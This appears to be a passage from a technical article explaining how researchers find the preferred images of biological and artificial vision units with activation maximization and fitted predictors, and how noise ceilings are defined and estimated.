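# Finding the preferred images of artificial vision units with a fitted predictor, and what a noise ceiling can vouch for

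## Preferred images in brains and in artificial networks

The image that makes a visual neuron respond most strongly is called its preferred image. Neuroscientists have looked for such images for most of a century, reasoning that they give a first clue to what a neuron contributes to sight. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed the idea and look for the preferred images of components inside an image classifier.

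### Units and responses

A unit is one neuron in a brain, or one neuron or channel in an artificial network, and its response to an image is a single number. Neurons in the visual cortex signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so experimenters get this number by placing an electrode beside a cell and counting its spikes in a short window after an image appears. For *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4* (2024), experimenters showed two macaques each image for 120 milliseconds. In V1, the first cortical area on the visual pathway, they counted spikes from 40 to 160 milliseconds after the image appeared. In V4, which is further along, they started the count at 70 milliseconds because responses there begin later.

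Other laboratories measure light instead. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, used mice whose neurons carry a protein that glows brighter when calcium enters the cell, as it does during spiking. They summed each neuron's estimated activity over half a second. In both the spike and calcium studies, each neuron's response becomes a single number that leaves out its time course.

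A trial is one presentation of an image together with the response it evoked. A second trial with the same image rarely evokes the same response. In *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* (2025), the experimenters repeatedly showed anaesthetized cats the same short film. One neuron's responses on single trials stayed fairly close to its average, while another's strayed far from it. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, attributes much of such trial-to-trial variation to the firing threshold. The voltage inside the cell varies little between trials, but the threshold turns that small variation into a large variation in firing rate. Awake animals add further variation. The mice that Walker and colleagues recorded ran on a treadmill, moved their eyes and dilated their pupils,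 which the experimenters could measure but not control.

Most of this research uses convolutional networks, which Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) describe in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*. A convolutional network consists of layers of units. Each unit combines the outputs of a small patch of the layer below using weights set by training, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. The same set of weights, called a filter, applies at every position in the image, so "unit" can mean either the filter at one position or the filter at all positions together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, call the first a "neuron" and the second a "channel".

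Vision transformers, a more recent design, cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a long list of numbers, and let every patch exchange information with every other. They have no channels in the convolutional sense, so Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, pick one entry in a patch's list, pool its values over all the patches, and treat the result as the counterpart of a channel. This is a reasonable analogy, but not the only possible one.

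In both designs the response is an activation, a number computed from the pixels and the weights. Once training has fixed the weights, the same image gives the same activation on every run, unless the network has built-in randomness. Anyone who has the weights can also compute the gradient, which is a measure, for each pixel, of how much the activation would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter.

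### From edges to activation maximization

Walker and colleagues trace the search for effective stuimuli to single nerve fibre recordings by Adrian and Bronk in 1928 and Hartline in 1938. Its most famous episode came in 1958, in a basement at Johns Hopkins Hospital. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that he and Torsten Wiesel spent about a month showing cats spots and rings of light. Spots worked well on cells in the retina, but cells in the cortex barely responded.

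Then they got an unusually stable recording from one cell, which lasted nine hours. The first three or four hours produced no results. Then, as they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector, the cell began to fire rapidly. After some experimenting, they worked out that it was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot. The cell responded to this line only within a narrow range of orientations. According to *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016), orientation selectivity guided their research on visual neurons from then on.

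Hubel and Wiesel found a stimulus that worked by accident, in an afternoon, but Hubel recalls that they then spent months worrying that some optical artifact had fooled them. In single passes of the electrode, they met several cells in a row with different best orientations, evidence that he thought would have convinced anyone.

For decades afterwards researchers chose their stimuli by hunch, precedent and luck. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, list the properties identified this way, from orientation, direction of motion and depth to faces, bodies and places. In each case researchers treated a strongly activating image as a hypothesis about the information the neuron encodes. This approach is harder to apply when experimenters show a neuron a broad mix of pictures, because most visual neurons then respond strongly to images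 with little in common, such as Wang and Ponce's example of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Hand-picked stimuli may also miss the image that drives the cell hardest, a concern that Xiao and Kreiman (2020) raise in *XDream*. A researcher who tests only faces and houses, for example, will learn only which of the two drives the cell harder.

No experiment can test every possible image. Walker and colleagues shrank their pictures to 64 by 36 grey pixels before giving them to their model. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible pictures has more than five thousand digits. At one image a second, a laboratory can show 3,600 in an hour. Almost all of the possible pictures are visual static, but those that might activate a neuron are still far too many to test.

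The problem is smaller for artificial networks, because a researcher can run a million photographs through one and look at the few that activate a unit most. But these photographs often don't show clearly what the unit prefers, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give two reasons in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The collection may lack the most informative image. And if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, the researcher can't tell from it whether the bird or the branch activated the unit.

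Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, dropped the restriction to existing images. They started from random pixels, computed the gradient of one unit's activation, changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the activation, rescaled the image to a fixed overall strength, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising. The method uses the same calculus as training a network, but adjusts the image instead of the weights. They named the technique activation maximization, and many later papers call it feature visualization.

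Without further limits, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that resembles nothing yet activates the unit very strongly. Nguyen and colleagues call such pictures "rubbish examples". Researchers therefore constrain the search by blurring the image between steps, shifting it at random, or allowing only pictures that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. These constraints make the results easier to interpret, but Olah and colleagues point out that with a strong learned constraint, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the constraint.

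### Two routes to a preferred image

Activation maximization is a form of direct search, in which researchers query the unit itself. It is the easy form because they can compute a gradient through the network. They cannot do this in a brain, because no instrument can measure how a neuron's spike count would change if one pixel on the screen became brighter.

Direct search on a living neuron has to proceed by trial and error. Xiao and Kreiman describe XDream, a system in which a generator network turns lists of numbers into pictures. The experimenter shows a batch of these pictures and scores each by the neuron's response. A genetic algorithm then produces the next batch from the lists that scored best. They limited the search to 10,000 presentations, which they consider feasible in an animal. Wang and Ponce run similar searches in macaques, in V1, V4 and the still later posterior inferotemporal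 cortex, using the mean firing rate as the score.

The approach has limits. In Wang and Ponce's experiments, responses from one recording site guide the search in each session, and each candidate image is scored from a single noisy presentation. The search can find only images that the generator can produce. Any new question about the cell, such as how it would respond to the same picture upside down, requires more recording time. Walker and colleagues dismissed the adaptive methods they knew of as impractical, arguing that an experiment either yields too few responses per cell or has to be confined to a narrow space of stimuli. Given the macaque work, that judgment now looks too harsh for a search on one site at a time, though it still holds for thousands of neurons at once.

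The second route searches a model of the neuron instead of the neuron itself. Experimenters show an animal thousands of images and record from many neurons simultaneously. They then train a deep network on the pairs of images and responses until it can predict each neuron's response to a new image. Neuroscientists call the result an encoding model or a digital twin, though "fitted predictor" is a plainer name. Because the predictor is an artificial network, it has a gradient, and researchers can run activation maximization on it. This search is called inversion. Walker and colleagues took the procedure from Erhan and colleagues' work in machine learning, where it had been modelled on neuroscience.

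Fitting a predictor also helps with the shortage of trials and with the noise. No trial is wasted on a discarded candidate, because each image provides data about every neuron in the recording. Noise that would obscure a comparison between two single presentations partly averages out over thousands of them. Once the predictor is fitted, predicting responses to new images requires no further recordings. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, ran 1.2 million photographs through digital twins of macaque V1 and V4 neurons to find the ones with the highest and lowest predicted responses. Showing a monkey all of these photographs once would take more than eighty hours at four images a second, the pace of Wang and Ponce's experiments.

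However, inversion directly finds the predictor's preferred image, which may not be the neuron's. The search favors anything that raises the predictor's output, including through quirks that the neuron does not share. Synthesized images also differ from the photographs used to train the predictor, and Walker and colleagues warn that deep networks do not necessarily generalize far beyond their training data.

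### Record, fit, invert, accept

The full method answers this worry with a final step of quality control. It runs as follows.

1. Record. Show the animal a large set of images once each and a small set many times over, and store every response.
2. Fit. Train a predictor on the images that appeared once, and test it on the repeated ones.
3. Invert. Search the predictor for the image with the highest predicted response under stated limits, such as a fixed contrast. Neuroscientists call this image the most exciting input, or MEI.
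4. Accept. Keep only units that respond reliably from trial to trial and that the predictor predicts well. The yardstick for "well" is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the recorded responses that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise.

The order of the last two steps is partly a matter of convenience. Walker and colleagues chose their neurons first and synthesized images only for those, which saves computing time, but choosing the neurons determines which images are accepted in either order. They also checked the finished images by showing them to the same neurons on later days. Lad and colleagues described each neuron's selectivity in an English sentence and generated new images from it, but they measured the effect of those images in the digital twin rather than in the real neurons. Conclusions from such a test can be no more reliable than the twin, so they depend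 mostly on the acceptance step.

Someone who has an artificial network's weights has little need for the first three steps. They can compute the gradient directly, and a fitted predictor would only approximate a unit they can already query. The fourth step is still relevant because activation maximization has no equivalent check. Activation maximization produces a picture for any unit, and researchers mostly judge the picture by whether they recognize something in it. Recognizability is weak evidence when the search is constrained to make pictures recognizable.

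Synthesized images that look clear can still mislead. Olah and colleagues show a channel whose image suggests the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they forced the search to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the channel seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with roughly the right texture and colour. They discovered this by examining one channel closely, which is impractical for a network with thousands of channels. A numerical threshold, fixed in advance and applied without looking at the image, would provide a general rule for when to trust an image of a unit.

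In neuroscience that threshold depends on the noise ceiling, which in turn depends on the natural variation in brain responses from one trial to the next. A trained network usually returns the same number each time it is given the same image. Can researchers still apply the whole method, including the acceptance step, to units inside artificial vision networks? If repeated trials cannot provide the noise ceiling there, what could replace them?

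## Fitting the predictor and inverting it

Fitting sets the predictor's weights, and inversion then holds them fixed and searches for an image. The recorded data usually do not determine all of the weights, which causes much of the trouble with inverted images.

### A shared core and one readout per neuron

Walker and colleagues recorded more than two thousand neurons in each mouse but showed only about five thousand different photographs, too few to train a separate deep network for each neuron. They therefore split the predictor into two parts, an arrangement that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes as typical of visual digital twins. A convolutional core, shared by all the neurons, turns the picture into a grid of features. A small readout for each neuron then combines some of these features into one predicted response. Every neuron's data help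 train the core, so only the readout depends on a single neuron's data.

The core has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. Filters in the first layer cover 15 by 15 pixels, and those in the next two cover 7 by 7 positions of the previous layer. The core passes on the outputs of all three layers, which gives 96 features at every position. These range from simple local patterns to combinations of them.

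A V1 neuron responds to only a small part of the screen, so the readout also has to work out where that part is. One option is to give every feature at every position its own weight. On a grid of 64 by 36 positions this would take 221,184 weights per neuron, to be fitted from 4,477 training images. Walker and colleagues instead gave each neuron a single point with coordinates $(x_i, y_i)$ and let training adjust the coordinates along with the weights. The predicted response of neuron $i$ is

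$$o^{(i)} = f\left(\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{w}^{(i,j)\top}\, \mathbf{v}^{(j)}_{x_i,y_i} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}^{(j)}_{x_i,y_i}$ is the list of features at the neuron's point, $\mathbf{w}^{(i,j)}$ is the neuron's list of weights, $b_i$ is an offset, and $f$ is a nonlinear function that keeps the prediction positive. If the point falls between grid positions, the model interpolates from the positions around it.

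The sum over $j$ runs over $\ell$ versions of the feature grid at different spatial scales, made by blurring it repeatedly. On a sharp grid, the prediction depends only on the few positions next to the point, so the gradient carries no information about a useful feature ten positions away. Blurring spreads that feature out enough for the gradient to move the point towards it.

Two more small networks account for the animal's behavior. The shifter uses the pupil's position to move every neuron's point by the same amount, because the whole image slides across the retina when a mouse moves its eyes. The modulator multiplies each neuron's prediction by a gain that depends on the mouse's running speed, its pupil size and how fast that size is changing.

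Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) used far fewer pictures in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*. Their data were existing V1 recordings from anaesthetized macaques shown 270 photographs 20 times each. Their network passes a picture of 33 by 33 pixels through two convolutional layers, each followed by a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood. A final "all-to-all" layer connects every remaining feature to every neuron. This layer works without learned coordinates because the pictures are small and the neurons' receptive fields (the parts of the visual field that affect them) all lie at the center of the image. They tried one, two and three convolutional layers, and two worked best, with an average normalized correlation of 0.56.

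Current digital twins keep the division into core and readout but often start from a larger core. For macaque V1, Lad and colleagues took the first layer of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and fine-tuned it on the recorded responses. Many mouse models now predict responses to films, so they also need memory of earlier frames. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) used an encoder that processes space and time together, with a separate readout for each recorded population. It applied such twins to populations totaling 116,705 neurons, all responding to the same films, although no one had recorded those neurons together.

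### Losses and early stopping

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Walker and colleagues used the Poisson loss. For $m$ neurons with recorded responses $r$ and predicted responses $\hat r$, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\hat r^{(i)} - r^{(i)}\log \hat r^{(i)}\right)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to one prediction is proportional to $1 - r/\hat r$, which is zero when the prediction equals the response. The loss formula comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard description of spike counts in which the variance equals the mean. Because strong responses vary more, an error of the same size adds less to the loss when the response is strong. Predicting 3 when the response was 2 raises the loss by 0.19 over a perfect prediction, while predicting 21 when it was 20 raises it by only 0.02.

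Kindel and colleagues used a squared error, divided by the variance of the neuron's responses across images:

$$L_n = \frac{\sum_i (y_{n,i} - A_{n,i})^2}{\mathrm{var}_i(A_{n,i})}$$

Here $A_{n,i}$ is the mean response of neuron $n$ to image $i$, and $y_{n,i}$ is the prediction. The division stops neurons whose firing rates vary most from dominating the total.

Kindel and colleagues found that squared error beat a log-likelihood loss, while Walker and colleagues got their best results with the Poisson loss. The data may explain the difference. Kindel and colleagues fitted averages over 20 trials, whose remaining noise is small and roughly bell-shaped, which suits squared error. Walker and colleagues fitted single trials. Neither paper tests this explanation.

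With either loss, a network this flexible can memorize the noise in its training data. Both groups guarded against this with early stopping. Walker and colleagues set aside 523 of their 5,000 images and tracked the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on them. If ten passes through the training images brought no improvement, they stopped and went back to the best version. They then cut the learning rate to a fifth and trained again with the same stopping rule. Kindel and colleagues trained on 66% of their images (about 178), used 14% (about 38) to decide when to stop, and kept 20% (about 54) for the final evaluation.

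Walker and colleagues also penalized first-layer filters with abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. This penalty makes the fit more stable, but some of the smoothness in the final preferred images may come from it and not from the neurons. They trained four copies of each network from different random starting weights, which they needed for the inversion.

### How accuracy grows with data

Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies of digital twins to estimate how much recording a good fit requires. They measured accuracy as the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE), meaning the share of a neuron's variance that a model captures after setting aside the part due to noise. In mouse V1, macaque V1 and macaque V4, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of recording time $t$:

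$$\mathrm{FEVE} = \sigma(a \log t + c)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. Extending the curves to 80% gives about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 for mouse V1 and 26 for macaque V4. A session with current electrodes lasts at most three or four hours, so V4 would need recordings over several days.

These projections are rough because the studies used different images and processed the data differently. They are also best-case estimates, since most of the test images were of the same kind as the training images, and images made by inverting the predictor are not.

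Recording one neuron for longer also helps only up to a point. In simulations, Mineault and colleagues gave the predictor a core that lacked some of the features driving the neuron. The whole curve shrank:

$$\mathrm{FEVE} = R^2_{\mathrm{core}}\;\sigma(a \log t + b \log R^2_{\mathrm{core}} + c)$$

If the core's features can account for only 70% of the explainable variance, accuracy never rises above 70%, no matter how long the recording is. The same formula closely fitted real results from mouse V1.

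The core also improves much more slowly than the readout with more data. In the mouse data, the constant $a$ was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data multiplies the ratio of explained to unexplained variance by about 2.2 for the readout but only 1.1 for the core. This strongly favors pooling recordings from many animals. Mineault and colleagues cite a core trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. It needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

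It is unclear how far such curves extend. *OmniMouse* (2026), a study of brain models trained on 150 billion tokens of neural data, reports that there is no consensus on whether the scaling laws of machine learning apply to single neurons. It cites conflicting results, including Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), who found that larger models matched behavior better while their match to neural data leveled off.

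### Climbing the gradient

Once the predictor fits well enough, the search for a preferred image can begin. Walker and colleagues ran the following procedure separately for each neuron.

1. Start with an image of random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron's predicted response in each of the four trained copies, and average the four gradients.
3. Weaken the fine detail in the averaged gradient with a low-pass filter.
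4. Add the filtered gradient to the image.
5. Blur the image slightly, using less blur each time.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the image settles.
7. Adjust the image to a standard mean brightness and contrast.

Without the averaging, filtering, blurring and adjustment, this procedure would be plain gradient ascent. Plain ascent can fail even with a predictor that seems perfect, and a unit small enough to work out by hand shows why.

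### A two-pixel unit

Suppose an image has just two neighboring pixels, $a$ and $b$, measured as departures from mid-gray. The real unit's response, relative to its resting rate, is $r = a + b$. We fix the contrast by requiring $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The preferred image then has two equally bright pixels, $(0.71, 0.71)$, and produces a response of 1.41.

Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness. As an extreme case, suppose they are equal in every photograph and training produces the predictor $\hat r = 3a - b$. When $a = b$, both formulas give $2a$, so the predictor is right about every training and held-out photograph, and its correlation with the true responses is exactly 1. Neither early stopping nor more photographs would reveal the error.

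We then invert the predictor by following its gradient to the image with the highest predicted response. The gradient is $(3, -1)$ everywhere, so under the contrast limit the search ends at $(0.95, -0.32)$, one bright pixel beside a dark one. The predicted response to this image is 3.16, but the unit's real response is 0.63, less than half its response to an ordinary photograph with two bright pixels.

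The error comes from the random starting weights. Any predictor of the form $(1+k)a + (1-k)b$ gives the correct output for every photograph, whatever $k$ is. Each training step changes the two weights in proportion to the two pixels. Because the pixels are equal, both weights change by the same amount and their difference never changes. The predictor $3a - b$ has $k = 2$ because its weights happened to start 4 apart.

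### What each constraint prevents

Averaging over copies reduces errors of this kind. Suppose four copies start from different random weights and end up with $k$ equal to 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. Their average has $k = 0.25$, and inverting it gives $(0.86, 0.51)$. The real unit responds to this with 1.37, close to the maximum. Walker and colleagues found that using four networks gave a better estimate of the gradient and reduced fine-grained noise. But averaging can't remove an error that all the copies share, for example because they have the same architecture.

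The blur and the low-pass filter also suppress fine-grained noise. According to Walker and colleagues, this noise obscures the useful part of the gradient and depends heavily on the starting image, so it does most harm early in the search. The blur is therefore strongest at the beginning, so that the broad shape forms before the detail. The low-pass filter multiplies each spatial frequency $(\omega_x, \omega_y)$ in the gradient by a factor proportional to $(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2)^{-\alpha}$. The filter is mild at their setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, which gives a pattern ten times finer 63% as much weight, but they chose that value by judging how the resulting images looked.

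In the two-pixel example, blurring can mean replacing each pixel with three quarters of its own value plus a quarter of its neighbor's. This turns $(0.95, -0.32)$ into $(0.63, 0)$. Restoring the contrast then gives $(1, 0)$, and the real response rises from 0.63 to 1.

Fixing the contrast is necessary because many units respond more strongly to any pattern when its contrast goes up. For $r = a + b$, doubling both pixels doubles the response, so there is no best image without a limit. Walker and colleagues fixed the root-mean-square contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values) after the search, whereas Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image throughout the search. The timing makes no difference for a linear unit. But for some units the best pattern may depend on the contrast, so an image adjusted after the search may not be the best one at its final contrast.

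Each of these constraints relies on an assumption about the unit that may be wrong. Suppose the real unit were $3a - b$, which detects a bright pixel beside a darker one. Its responses to the photographs would be the same, so the training data and the fitted copies would be the same too. The table shows how both possible units respond to the image that each search finds. The last row is for a search restricted to images that could be photographs.

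| Search | Image found | Response if the unit is $a + b$ | Response if the unit is $3a - b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent on $3a - b$ | (0.95, −0.32) | 0.63 | 3.16 |
| Same, then one blur | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Average of four copies | (0.86, 0.51) | 1.37 | 2.06 |
| Photographs only | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The searches that are safest for a unit that prefers smooth images are the worst for a unit that prefers an edge. If neighboring pixels never differed, no photograph could show which of the two a unit prefers. In real photographs they sometimes differ, so photographs provide some evidence about fine detail, but less than about broad patterns.

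Walker and colleagues report that, for their selected neurons, searches from different random images ended with the same shape. They infer that the search doesn't get stuck in local maxima (images that score higher than all similar images but lower than the best one) and that these neurons have few obvious invariances, or changes to the image that leave the response the same. But this consistency shows only that the search reliably finds the predictor's maximum. In the two-pixel example, every starting image leads to the same wrong answer.

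### Searching for a chosen response

Kindel and colleagues started with random pixels and changed them until the predicted firing rate reached a target, rather than its maximum. They set the targets in advance from various percentiles of the neuron's firing rates. They ran this search on a few neurons that the network predicted well. For one neuron, the images showed a spot with a contrasting surround, and for another, a striped patch like those described in textbooks. For two others, they showed more abstract patterns that no simple local filter captures.

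A moderate target keeps the search away from responses that the neuron never gave during the recording, for which the predictor had no data. But many images can produce the same predicted rate. A 33 by 33 pixel image has 1,089 values, and fixing the predicted rate removes only one degree of freedom, so the random starting image strongly influences which image the search finds. Comparing images at several target rates can still show which features grow stronger as the predicted rate rises.

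### Restricting the search to plausible images

Another way to avoid strange images is to restrict the search with an image prior, a model of which pictures are likely to occur. XDream's generator network acts as one such prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $s(x)$ the unit's activation. They look for a whole distribution of images, $q$, whose average activation reaches a chosen level $m$ while $q$ stays as close as possible to $p$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over images drawn from $q$.

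To solve this, subtract $\beta$ times the average activation from the divergence and set the derivative to zero. This gives $\log(q/p) = \beta s$ plus a constant, and so

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ grows with the required activation. Suppose that only three pictures exist, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and activations of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 2$, their probabilities become 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9%. The rare picture that activates the unit most becomes far more common but does not take over. A picture with zero probability under $p$ stays at zero, however strongly it activates the unit.

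Zhou and colleagues use this framework to criticize ordinary activation maximization. A search that maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ is a penalty for rough or unnatural images, finds the most probable image under a density proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. The penalty therefore acts as a crude prior. In high dimensions, the most probable image may look nothing like a typical one. For example, if each pixel of a 64 by 36 image is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is uniform gray. But almost every image drawn lies at a distance of about 48 from that gray image, which is the square root of the number of pixels (2,304).

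To draw images from $q$, they use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished picture, then shifts the current noisy one slightly in the direction that makes the estimate activate the unit more. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen features of the vision model DINOv3. These features come from a second network, trained to split the model's activity into sparser and more interpretable parts, and are not single channels.

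With activation kept at similar levels, four human raters rated each set of images from 1 to 4 for how clearly it showed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO, a form of activation maximization, and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model with text prompts. These ratings are good evidence that EnergyDPS images are easier to interpret, but weaker evidence that they describe the features correctly.

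In another test, extra guidance pushed the images increasingly close to a fixed text description. Their content changed substantially, but the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Even an accurate activation value therefore doesn't determine what an image shows, so something else in the search must determine it.

Zhou and colleagues worked with features whose activations they could compute directly. When a fitted predictor stands in for a neuron, a prior also keeps the search near the photographs on which the predictor was tested, though a large enough $\beta$ can still pull the search away from them.

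Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, raise the same objection to priors that Olah and colleagues raised to learned constraints: a face in the result may come from the faces the generator learned to draw. Zhou and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their prior may favor natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter for the model. In the last row of the table, for example, a search limited to photographs misses more than half of the possible response of the unit $3a - b$. A prior makes sense for finding which realistic images drive a unit, but it can rule out the image that drives the unit most.

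### Equal accuracy, different internals

The two-pixel predictors are artificial, but Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, found something similar in working digital twins. They trained eight twins on V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. Each twin has a visual encoder that turns every video frame into 108 features, a recurrent network that combines the features of five frames in sequence, and a readout for each mouse. All eight used the same data and a Poisson loss, and differed only in the visual encoder.

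After training, the researchers froze the encoders and fed them striped patterns in eight orientations. They trained a simple linear classifier to identify the orientation from the 108 features. Two of the twins predicted neural responses almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But the classifier was right 78% of the time using the first twin's features and 61% using the second's, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same two twins scored nearly the same on a test of contrast detection. Individual units inside the eight encoders also differed in their tuning to orientation, contrast and fineness of detail.

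Across the eight designs, twins that predicted responses better still tended to do better on the orientation test, with a correlation of 0.79. But eight designs are few, and Lima and colleagues treat the trend as descriptive.

They did not invert the twins, so the consequences for preferred images are uncertain. Two twins could differ on the test but predict the same response to every image if their encoders contain information about orientation that the readouts ignore. It seems more likely that some of the difference reaches the output, at least for images unlike the training videos. Inverting all eight twins for the same neurons and comparing the pictures would test this directly. If the pictures differed, the average would have to cover several architectures, not just copies of one.

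### Different restarts, different images

Bladon and Bent inverted a much larger predictor. TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, predicts functional MRI signals, which track blood oxygen rather than spikes, at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. It takes its visual features from V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer network trained on video. Each search targeted the average predicted signal across a whole brain region, so each "unit" pools the activity of very many neurons.

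The search used no learned image prior. It built each grayscale picture from waves on a coarse 64-by-64 grid, which kept out the finest detail, and took 3,000 gradient steps. It maximized the predicted activity of the target region minus the average activity everywhere else, with a small penalty on the total strength of the waves. The subtraction was necessary because TRIBE v2's predictions for nearby regions rise and fall together, so a search on the target alone tends to find images that drive many regions at once.

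For each of seven regions, the search ran from five random starting points. The general character of a region's images was stable across restarts. Images for V1 had small oriented edges, those for V4 had larger curves, and those for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, all contained parts of faces. The arrangement of these parts changed from one restart to the next. Even the same starting point could lead to a different image, because the low-precision arithmetic on the graphics card was not exactly repeatable.

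This contrasts with the stable shapes that Walker and colleagues found, but they searched a three-layer core for single V1 neurons and averaged over four copies. A whole face region may respond equally well to many arrangements of eyes and noses, in which case the variation would be real. Or the search may be stopping at different local maxima of a very complicated function. Five restarts are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

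The predicted activation isn't enough to decide which image to trust. The optimized face image reached 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a real face, although Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph. A color version reached 0.343 but had a layer of fine texture over the face, which they attribute to the search exploiting V-JEPA 2's features. They did not show the images to anyone in a scanner, so the fourfold increase might be a real effect on the brain or a prediction error, like the 3.16 that the two-pixel predictor gave for an image that the real unit barely responded to.

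The clearest face came from a run with a lower predicted activation than the highest run, and Bladon and Bent put it into their published grid in place of another image. They recommend inspecting several restarts to choose a representative picture instead of taking the one with the highest activation. That can work for the face area, because they know from decades of research to look for a face. For a neuron whose preference nobody knows, choosing the most recognizable picture favors whatever the researcher already expects to see.

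## How a noise ceiling is defined and estimated

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that any predictor could reach with the same recordings. A raw correlation is hard to interpret without it. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and recorded responses, which may come from an excellent predictor of a noisy neuron or from a poor predictor of a reliable one. Comparing the correlation with the noise ceiling distinguishes the two cases.

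### The best possible correlation

On trial $j$, the response to image $x$ is the sum of two parts:

$$r_j(x) = s(x) + \eta_j(x)$$

The signal $s(x)$ is the unit's average response to image $x$ over infinitely many trials. The noise $\eta_j(x)$ is the difference between the response on trial $j$ and the signal. It averages zero for every image and is assumed to be independent across trials. The signal variance $S$ is the variance of $s(x)$ across images. The noise variance $N$ is the variance of the responses across repeats of one image, averaged over images.

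Experimenters usually compare predictions with the mean response over $n$ trials, $\bar r$. Averaging leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by $n$, so the variance of $\bar r$ across images is $S + N/n$.

A predictor $f$ that receives only the image cannot anticipate the noise. Its covariance with the mean response therefore comes entirely from the signal, which means that $\mathrm{Cov}(f,\bar r) = \mathrm{Cov}(f,s)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into a correlation:

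$$\mathrm{Corr}(f,\bar r) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\,\sqrt{S+N/n}} = \mathrm{Corr}(f,s)\,\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N/n}}$$

The term $\mathrm{Corr}(f,s)$ cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 when the predictor reproduces the signal, give or take a constant offset and a positive scaling factor. The noise ceiling is therefore

$$c_n = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N/n}}$$

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a tutorial, proves the same result for every possible function of the image, so a larger network or a better training method cannot exceed the limit.

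Normalized correlation is the raw correlation divided by $c_n$. By the equation above, it equals $\mathrm{Corr}(f,s)$, the predictor's correlation with the noise-free signal, which cannot be recorded directly.

Suppose a unit has a signal variance of 1 and a single-trial noise variance of 4. With ten trials per image, the ceiling is $\sqrt{1/1.4}$, or 0.845. With one trial, it is $\sqrt{1/5}$, or 0.447. A predictor that correlates 0.60 with the ten-trial mean has a normalized correlation of 0.60/0.845, or 0.71. The same predictor would correlate 0.32 with single trials, and dividing by 0.447 again gives 0.71. Dividing by the ceiling therefore removes the effect of the number of trials on the correlation.

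Squaring 0.71 gives 0.50, so this predictor accounts for half of the signal variance if its predictions are on the right scale. Mineault and colleagues extended their curves to 80% of explainable variance, which corresponds to a normalized correlation of 0.89.

### Estimating the ceiling for an average of trials

No one can observe $S$ and $N$ directly, so the ceiling has to be estimated from the recordings. *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?* (Sahani and Linden, 2002) provided the estimate that many later methods build on. Sahani and Linden recorded from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized mice and rats while playing minute-long sequences of random chords, each repeated 10 or 20 times. They wanted to know how much of the response a model could explain by adding up the sound energy at each pitch and delay with fixed weights.

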